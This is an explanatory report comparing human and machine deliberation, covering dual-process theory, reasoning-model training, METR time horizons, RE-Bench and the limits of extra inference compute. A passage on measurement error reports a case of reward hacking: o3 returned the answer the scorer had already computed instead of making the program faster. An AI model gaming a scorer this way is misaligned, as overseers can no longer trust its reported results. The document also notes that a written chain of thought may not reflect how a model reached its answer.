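# Where deliberate machine reasoning is likely to exceed human reasoning, and where it is not

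## Slow reasoning in people and in machines

Deliberative reasoning is working through a problem in successive steps before answering. People do it when they multiply long numbers, plan a journey with several connections or look for the flaw in an argument. Since 2024 some artificial intelligence systems have done something comparable. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text piece by piece, and many now write out intermediate work, sometimes pages of it, before they give an answer. Whether this slow machine reasoning surpasses the human kind on a given problem depends partly on what each consists of. Psychologists had already debated the nature of human deliberation for about fifty years when these systems appeared.

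In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people immediately think of ten cents. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Finding the right answer takes a few steps. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. That sum equals 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. Each step uses the result of the one before, which the person has to remember.

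### The dual-process account and its critics

The usual explanation in psychology assumes two kinds of mental process. A fast one produces "ten cents" without effort, and a slow, laborious one may then correct it. The distinction is ancient, but *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces its modern form to Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans's research on reasoning in the 1970s. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. Each label gradually acquired a long list of features. System 1 was supposed to be fast, unconscious, automatic, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 slow, conscious, controlled, rule-based and correct.

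Much of the evidence comes from tasks that set logic against belief. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich describe, people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Belief also led people to accept invalid arguments. Told that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, 71% wrongly agreed that it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. When the conclusion was both invalid and unbelievable, acceptance fell to 10%. So both logic and belief affect the answers. Critics replied that this shows two influences, not two processes, and Evans and Stanovich agree. They argue for two processes because people who are hurried, or who must memorise something at the same time, reason less logically and rely more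 on belief. If the added burden had merely made people guess, both logic and belief should have had less influence on their answers.

The main objection is that the features on the two lists do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control are correlated, and that psychologists should drop the two-part typology. A practised typist, for example, types intentionally and can stop at will, which are System 2 features, but also finds the keys quickly and with hardly any effort, which are System 1 features.

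Evans and Stanovich had already dropped most of the list. They keep two defining features of slow thinking: it draws on working memory, the small store for what a person is currently thinking about, and it supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person entertains a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. They treat the other features as frequent but not defining. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a theory whose one defining feature need not correlate with anything else makes no predictions. This is a fair objection to a theory of the mind, but it has less force against a definition, which only needs to identify the activity being discussed.

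Research on the bat-and-ball puzzle has cast doubt on the older view that slow thought corrects wrong intuitions. In these studies, people answer first under a tight deadline, often while holding something else in memory, and then again without a time limit. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews this work and finds that people who end up with the right answer have often already given it on the first attempt. Slow thought corrects a wrong first answer less often. The review also cites a large study of such trick problems in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. The experiments cannot exclude brief deliberation before the first answer, and De Neys concedes that no specific number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation.

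### A minimal definition

In this report, a person or a machine deliberates when it goes through successive steps before answering, keeps the result of a step available, and uses it in a later one. Deliberation in this sense need not be slow, effortful or conscious, and the answer need not be correct.

Some awkward cases show what counts as deliberation. Someone who sees "five cents" at a glance has answered correctly without deliberating. Someone who needs a minute to recall a former colleague's name hasn't deliberated either if the name simply surfaces, because there were no steps. A person who reasons carefully from a false premise to a false conclusion has deliberated, and so has a person who builds a case for something he already believed. Building such a case is justification, which *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists as one use of deliberation, along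 with response control, response generation and regulation. The comparison between people and machines is mostly about generation, which means finding an answer one did not have.

The hardest case is a language model that answers straight away. It still performs a long sequence of arithmetic operations, which could be called steps. The definition counts its answer as immediate because the sequence has a fixed length and the model writes down no intermediate result to return to. This is partly a convention, since a person's brain also does a great deal between hearing a question and blurting out a reply.

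### What limits human deliberation

Working memory is the tightest constraint. Laboratory estimates commonly put its capacity at about four separate items, or more if a person can group several into one familiar unit. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 without paper, for example, can easily forget the first product (47 × 80 = 3,760) while working out the second (47 × 6 = 282). Writing the first product down removes most of the difficulty.

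Human deliberation is also largely serial. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can hardly follow two unfamiliar arguments at once. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why.

With his colleague Jieyu Zheng, Meister has tried to put a number on the pace of it all. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Their plainest case is a fast typist copying a text at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit, which gives

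2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

People seem to process information slowly even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor must take in about 65 bits during inspection. In one record solve, inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The senses take in something like a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the ratio between these two rates perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

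"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" puts the speed of human thought at about 10 bits per second. The measurements it collects range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread probably comes from how the bits are counted. The paper gives 13 bits per second for following spoken English, while a study of speech in 17 languages found 39, and such results depend heavily on how predictable the analyst assumes language to be.

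The other dispute is about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only differences that matter to the task. When someone types, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reports that a neuroscientist at the university finds the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but expects much higher rates if unconscious processes such as walking are included. That objection matters little for deliberation, since working out a sum is a conscious task.

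More importantly, the figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people take in or give out the information a task requires, not how much work they do in between, so it is not the speed of reasoning itself. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among thirty legal moves gives out about five bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but may have thought very hard.

People also tire. After some hours of concentrated work, their attention wanders and they make more mistakes, though how soon this happens varies a lot with the task and how much they care about it. A long proof or audit therefore takes days, with sleep in between, and each morning the person has to work out from notes where they left off.

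### How a reasoning model deliberates

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. It uses a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights, together with fixed rules for multiplying and adding them. The network takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

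Each run of the network involves roughly the same amount of calculation, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a difficult sum. A model that has to answer the bat-and-ball question with a bare number must get to "five" in very few runs. If it first writes that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, it gets another run for each token of the working, and every later run takes the earlier lines as input. Developers call this intermediate text the chain of thought. It serves as external working memory, like the paper used by the person multiplying 47 by 86. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the model's own text as a scaffold for further reasoning, which lets the model try an approach, find an error and start again.

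A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to work in this way. Kempt and Lavie count OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the first. The training has several stages. In pretraining, the developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The network learns language, a wide range of facts, and something of how people set out an argument. The developers often then train it on a smaller set of problems with step-by-step solutions written by people, and the model learns to imitate the format.

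The stage after that no longer relies on imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the model tries a problem, usually many times over, and a checker decides whether each attempt succeeded. A checker is any procedure that tells right answers from wrong ones. For a mathematics exercise it may compare the final number with the known solution, and for a program it may run a set of tests. The training procedure then changes the weights to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the basic rule, which in simplified notation is

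change in weights ∝ average over attempts of (rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(aᵢ | s).

Here s is the problem, aᵢ is the i-th attempt, and π(aᵢ | s) is the model's current probability of producing that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The reward rᵢ is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise, and b is a baseline. A simple choice of baseline is the average reward. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The baseline is then 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. If all eight fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Practical systems refine this rule but keep the same principle.

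The training adjustment applies to the whole attempt, including the chain of thought, so habits that tend to precede accepted answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an unpromising approach, become more frequent even if no person marked them as good. Developers can also reward individual steps that a program can verify.

Zhang and colleagues describe a further extension in which the model's output includes actions as well as prose. The model can write a request to search the web or run a program. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, so the chain contains facts from outside as well as the model's own working.

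After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the amount of computation it uses per answer, called inference compute, can vary. The user or developer can raise it by allowing a longer chain of reasoning or by running several chains on the same question and choosing among the results. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetical operations per weight in use. With 100 billion weights in use, a 50-token reply takes about 10¹³ operations, and one with 20,000 tokens of working takes about 4 × 10¹⁵, or 400 times as many. A person can also decide to think for longer, but only within the limits of memory and fatigue, and whether machines escape those limits is a separate question.

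### The chain of thought as a partial record

The chain may be a transcript of how the model reached its answer, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this. Each run of the network involves billions of operations and produces one visible token, which can convey at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A model may well compute 7 × 8 inside a single run and write only 56, and it may likewise leave out steps that a reader would want to see.

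Training that checks only the final answer does not ensure that a model's written reasoning led to that answer. It gives the same reward to a chain that produced the answer, a chain with an error that happened not to matter, and a chain that had little to do with the answer. For example, the bat-and-ball question has appeared in so many books and articles that a model could have learned "five cents" in pretraining and still write out the algebra, because algebra usually precedes such answers. The working would look the same whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. Telling the two cases apart requires an intervention, such as altering a line of the working and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays at five cents when the altered line implies something else, the answer probably did not depend on that line.

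## What it means to exceed human reasoning

Most comparisons between people and machines score only the final answer. Even by that measure, the claim that machines reason better than people is ambiguous. It may mean that the best machine solves problems no person can solve, or that it makes fewer mistakes on problems people can also solve. It may also mean that the machine does better given the same time, money or practice.

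### Two imaginary reasoners

Suppose two reasoners, A and B, work on ten problems of increasing difficulty. A always solves the first seven and never solves the last three. B has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at any problem. An attempt by A takes an hour and costs $20, while an attempt by B takes ten minutes and costs $60. A learned from 500 practice problems and B from five million. After 500, B could not have solved any of the ten.

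| Comparison | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem within reach | 7th | 10th | B |
| Expected score, one attempt per problem | 7 | 6 | A |
| Expected score, one hour per problem, with a checker | 7 | almost 10 | B |
| Expected score, $60 per problem | 7 | 6 | A |
| Expected score after 500 practice problems | 7 | 0 | A |

B wins at equal time because it can make six attempts in an hour, and the chance that all six fail is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. But it needs a checker to pick out an attempt that worked. Without one, it would have to use a less dependable method, such as submitting its most common answer. The result at equal cost depends on the budget. At $120 a problem, B can afford two attempts and, with a checker, overtakes A with an expected score of 8.4.

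The right comparison depends on what the answers are for. A clinic with a steady supply of routine scans should hire A. A mathematician with one very hard problem and a program that checks proofs should prefer B, because one correct proof is enough.

### Choosing the human baseline

Whether a machine exceeds human reasoning also depends on the human baseline, meaning the people it is compared with and the conditions they worked under. For example, a machine might score 70 out of 100 on a chemistry exam on which the average adult scores 15, a working chemist 60 and the best living expert 85. It would exceed most people and most chemists, but not the best expert. A human team might beat even the best expert if its members fill the gaps in each other's knowledge.

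The ranking can change with the conditions, even when the people stay the same. The working chemist might reach 80 with a day in the library, which would put her ahead of the machine again. Pay matters too, since someone on a flat fee may give up on a question they would have kept working on for a bonus. And if the machine can run programs while the person has only a pencil, the result reflects the tools as well as the reasoning.

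Whether a machine outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. The contractors were skilled programmers, but they first had to learn the code. A machine that took three times as long as a maintainer would still have been faster than the contractors.

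### How METR measures a time horizon

The same METR study introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR wanted a scale that would outlast individual tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, an early language model, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and ranked all the tasks by how long they take a person. The shortest are single steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest take experts many hours.

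METR first establishes a human time for each task. For most of the original tasks it timed skilled people and averaged the runs in which they succeeded. Each model then attempts the tasks several times inside a harness, and a scorer marks the attempts. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* results for each model. In one convenient form it is

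p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

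80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.58 and predicts about 92% success on tasks that take a person four minutes and 28% on tasks that take 24 hours.

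The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in a few minutes. Such a horizon also does not show that the model beats people at five-hour tasks, because the human times come from people who succeeded and the calculation includes no human success rate. A model can reach a 50% rate by succeeding on half its attempts at every task, as B does, or by always solving half the tasks and never the rest, which is closer to A.

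In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He also points to differences from real work that METR lists: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. The objection to the sample is strongest against the absolute figures, because if the timed people were slow, every horizon is too long. But METR applies the same human times to every model, so a uniform error would not change the ranking of models or the rate of growth.

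### What a constant failure rate would predict

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that one uncorrected error ruins the whole, and that such errors arrive at a constant rate λ per minute of human working time. The chance of getting through a task of length t is then

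p(t) = e^(−λt).

The horizon for any success rate q is −ln q / λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels λ and leaves

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32.

So every model's 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon. The success rate should also halve each time the task length increases by the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

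Opus 4.5 falls well short of this. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long, or 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 came closer, at 18%, based on METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Both models failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant rate predicts from their 50% horizons.

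One likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. Some quick tasks may need an ability the model lacks, and some long ones may consist of a lot of routine work. Ord's assumption could still hold for individual tasks, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates also produces a ratio below 32%. Random error may also account for part of the gap. METR's upper limit for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

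The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs dependable answers. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% horizon does not address reliability and that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%. If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate consistent with its measured 50% horizon, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. Extending METR's logistic curve instead gives about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the gap between them supports Marcus's point.

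### The update of November 2026

To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and new models were beginning to solve most of them. In January METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the larger set soon became inadequate too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, another METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to measure new models through the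 end of the year.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The evaluation adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He reports that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, the 2025 study had found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, which is a little over threefold growth a year.

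If the working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon could be much shorter. It would be less than 4 hours at the ratio measured for Opus 4.5, and about 13 hours at Ord's constant failure rate.

Faisal reports that METR acknowledges most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Measuring them would mean paying experts to do each long task several times, with each attempt taking weeks. If the estimates for all tasks were twice the true times, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it was.

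Cheating is another source of error. An agent cheats when it gets the scorer to accept something other than the work it was supposed to do. In 2025, METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to make a program faster, found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that. METR has to look for such runs and decide how to count them, and any it misses make the measured horizon too long.

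Adding harder tasks solves the problem at the edge of the set only temporarily. Once models solve most of the new long tasks, METR will again have too few failures to tell how far beyond them the horizon lies. The figures also apply mainly to work with a checkable result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people on METR's new judgement tasks, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that such horizons carry over to real research.

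### RE-Bench and the crossing point

In 2024, METR compared people and machines under the same time limit, which a time horizon does not do. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks in machine learning. In one task, the participant tries to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip. Each solution gets a numerical score, so a participant can keep improving a solution and submit the best version. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

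With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most at the start, while the experts were still getting to know the code. The experts gained more from additional time, while agents often failed to build on earlier progress and did better when METR split a long budget into several short runs and kept the best result.

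In one case that the average scores don't show, an agent wrote faster code than any of the experts on the graphics-chip task. METR reached the longest human time budget, 32 hours, by combining separate attempts instead of asking one person to work for four days. The human baseline at that budget is therefore closer to a small group whose members work independently and submit their best result.

Newer agents have since surpassed the ones in that comparison. The estimated 50% horizon passed eight hours with Opus 4.6, although the confidence interval began at five hours, and the reported horizons of November 2026 are about a working week. This suggests that the crossing point on automatically scored tasks has moved well beyond the range of two to eight hours. It does not show where that point is now, or whether people would still pull ahead given enough time. To find out, current agents and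 experts would have to work on the same tasks with the same time budgets, including budgets of a week or more.

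## Why more deliberation helps machines, and when it stops helping

The agents in RE-Bench gained less from extra hours than the human experts did, but extra computation can still raise a machine's accuracy a great deal. The improvement depends on how the machine uses the computation and on whether there is a way to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

### Human limits and machine limits

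One argument for expecting machines to reason further than people builds on *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, in which the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) traces many features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours of life in which to learn, has one brain of fixed capacity, and can't copy its contents into another brain. These limits make each other worse. Someone who is short of time can't add brain capacity to make up for it, and can only get help from other people through speech, pictures or writing.

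The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Limited time, computation and communication hold back human reasoning.
2. Machines face these limits less tightly.
3. Machines can turn the extra resources into better answers.
4. So machine deliberation can go further than human deliberation.

Griffiths argues for something close to the first two premises. He concludes that machines that work under different limits will have a different kind of intelligence, which is a milder claim than the fourth line. The third premise is not from Griffiths, and it fails most often.

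The Rubik's cube illustrates the first premise. No scrambled cube needs more than 20 moves, but the table of shortest solutions is too large for anyone to memorise. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves and fit into a short booklet. These methods break the job into subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and Griffiths sees subgoals in general as a way of coping with too little computation. This account is plausible, though it explains known facts about people rather than predicting new ones. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI for Mathematics* that scarce resources may also help mathematicians choose carefully which problems to attempt. If so, a machine without those limits would lack that benefit.

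The second premise holds for some machines more than others. Griffiths illustrates the difference in available time with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. But money can't buy more data where little exists, as in cosmology, or where a program has to learn the habits of one new user.

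Developers can buy computation too, but a model can only take in a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested models with windows as small as 200,000 tokens. Once a run passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the earlier work with a summary written by the model. A summary can leave out something that matters later, just as a person's notes from the day before can.

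Machines differ most from people in communication. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, and each copy has everything the original learned. A copy's work on a particular problem isn't in the weights, though, so other copies need its text or its stored running state to use that work. Copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge, which matters a lot when they check each other. Some machines face all three limits, and Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow radio link.

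### Five ways to spend more computation

The simplest way to have a model deliberate more is to let it write a longer chain of thought, which gives it both more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tried to separate these two benefits by inserting meaningless characters, such as dots or spaces, just before the model's answer. These characters store nothing useful, so any gain should come from the additional computation. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and larger models gained much less. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of filler character and length, so it probably overstates the effect. With more than about a thousand filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in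 almost all cases, close to guessing among four options. In an earlier experiment they describe, models did worse when dots replaced their written reasoning, so the content of the steps seems to matter more than the space they take up.

A second way is to make many separate attempts. If each has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of N attempts is right is

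1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Researchers call this probability coverage. High coverage is only useful if someone can pick out the right answer, because on average 196 of the 200 are wrong.

Voting picks the answer that occurs most often. It needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Four right answers out of 200 would win only if no wrong answer occurred more than three times.

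Search, the fourth way, scores chains of reasoning before they are finished. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes it on this basis from repeated attempts, which are scored as completed answers. The score usually comes from a second model trained to estimate how promising a piece of reasoning is. The software drops the chains with low scores and extends the rest. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so the model would write about 10,000 steps on average to get a correct proof. If an evaluator recognised every bad step immediately, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all.

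Real evaluators are much less dependable than that, even on finished answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined Weaver, a scoring system that combines several weak evaluators. Submitting the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, compared with about 81% when other language models acted as judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method gave only about 43%, which was worse than relying on one judge.

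Finally, developers can use the computation in advance, by training the model on successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, giving both the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, the ordinary models were about as likely as the reasoning models to get at least one right answer in several attempts. On newer competition problems, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. The newer problems may need more reasoning, or the models may have seen more of the older ones in training, and Shojaee and colleagues could not tell which. The reasoning models also did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, which suggests that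 the training does more than make occasional successes more frequent.

### The arithmetic of a fallible checker

Take the 200 attempts again, with about four right answers and 196 wrong ones. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 24 answers, of which 20 are wrong. In general, if the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

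p / (p + f(1 − p)).

For p = 2%, this is about 17% when f is 10%, 67% when f is 1%, and 95% when f is 0.1%.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. If the software submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right one after N attempts is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + f(1 − p).

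Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. The results for p = 2% are as follows.

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 200 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% | 94% | 95% |
| None | 2% | 40% | 98% | 100% |

The last 175 attempts add less than one percentage point to the success rate with the worst checker, but more than double it with a perfect one. Whether extra attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on the checker, and past a certain point resources are better spent on checking.

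How often a checker accepts wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them, so a checker that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. Iyengar compared the tests that come with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with a larger set of tests taken as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably the stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

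A model solves the easiest problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts for this reason. If an accepted mistake does damage, such as a hidden bug in released software, trying again can be worse than stopping.

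Checkers also reject right answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75 rejected every answer, right or wrong, and these accounted for over 90% of all wrongful rejections. More attempts don't help when the checker rejects everything. Even a reasonable checker can do harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied a software agent that made one attempt at each repair, and found that using a model to filter its repairs lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%.

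A model trained on answers that a checker has accepted learns to imitate the wrong ones as well as the right ones. With a 2% success rate and a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, about five in six accepted answers are wrong. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of machine discovery, concludes that at a fixed rate of false acceptance, invalid results can accumulate faster than new valid ones. Training on those invalid results then makes the model produce more of them.

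### Attempts that share an error

The 98% coverage figure assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success, whatever happened on the others. But a model with an average success rate of 2% might always solve one problem in 50 and never solve the other 49, in which case 200 attempts would solve no more problems than one.

Real models are somewhere in between. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar calculates 61% from its actual success rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, gained 1.6 points on these problems, compared with the roughly five points expected if the two models failed independently. Software agents also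 tend to fail on the same problems. In a standard test of 500 software faults, there were 26 that none of 175 systems could fix.

Language-model checkers share errors too. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third got past at least six of eight judges. Replacing one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts barely changed the final success rate. On GPQA, where the judges disagreed more usefully, the same change added up to 4.8 points. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the risk in economic theory, where one model proposes a proof and another looks for errors in it. If both accept the same flawed lemma, the proof passes. People who learned separately also share errors, but because their communication is limited, they have more chance to make different ones.

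Voting has a similar weakness when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. If the 30% and 40% were swapped, adding attempts would make the vote more accurate. For the same Llama model, according to Iyengar, voting on MATH levels off near 43%, although coverage eventually reaches 98%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the study that produced those samples, drew 10,000 answers per problem and found that on many problems the right answer appeared too rarely to win the vote.

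### Measured gains from more inference compute

McFadyen and colleagues provide some of the best recent measurements. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five sets of problems, and added results from two cybersecurity tests with an overlapping group of models. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
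|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

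The rows aren't directly comparable, because the token budget grew about eightyfold on Humanity's Last Exam but less than twofold on SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens failing to improve results, since its budget grew more than six-hundredfold. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In the cybersecurity test with 71 separate tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

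McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it only confirmed receipt. The first condition gives the model a perfect checker, which people rarely have for real problems.

Even the 9.3 points come from lenient scoring, which counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. This is closer to measuring coverage than the accuracy of a final answer. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. On HealthBench in particular, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

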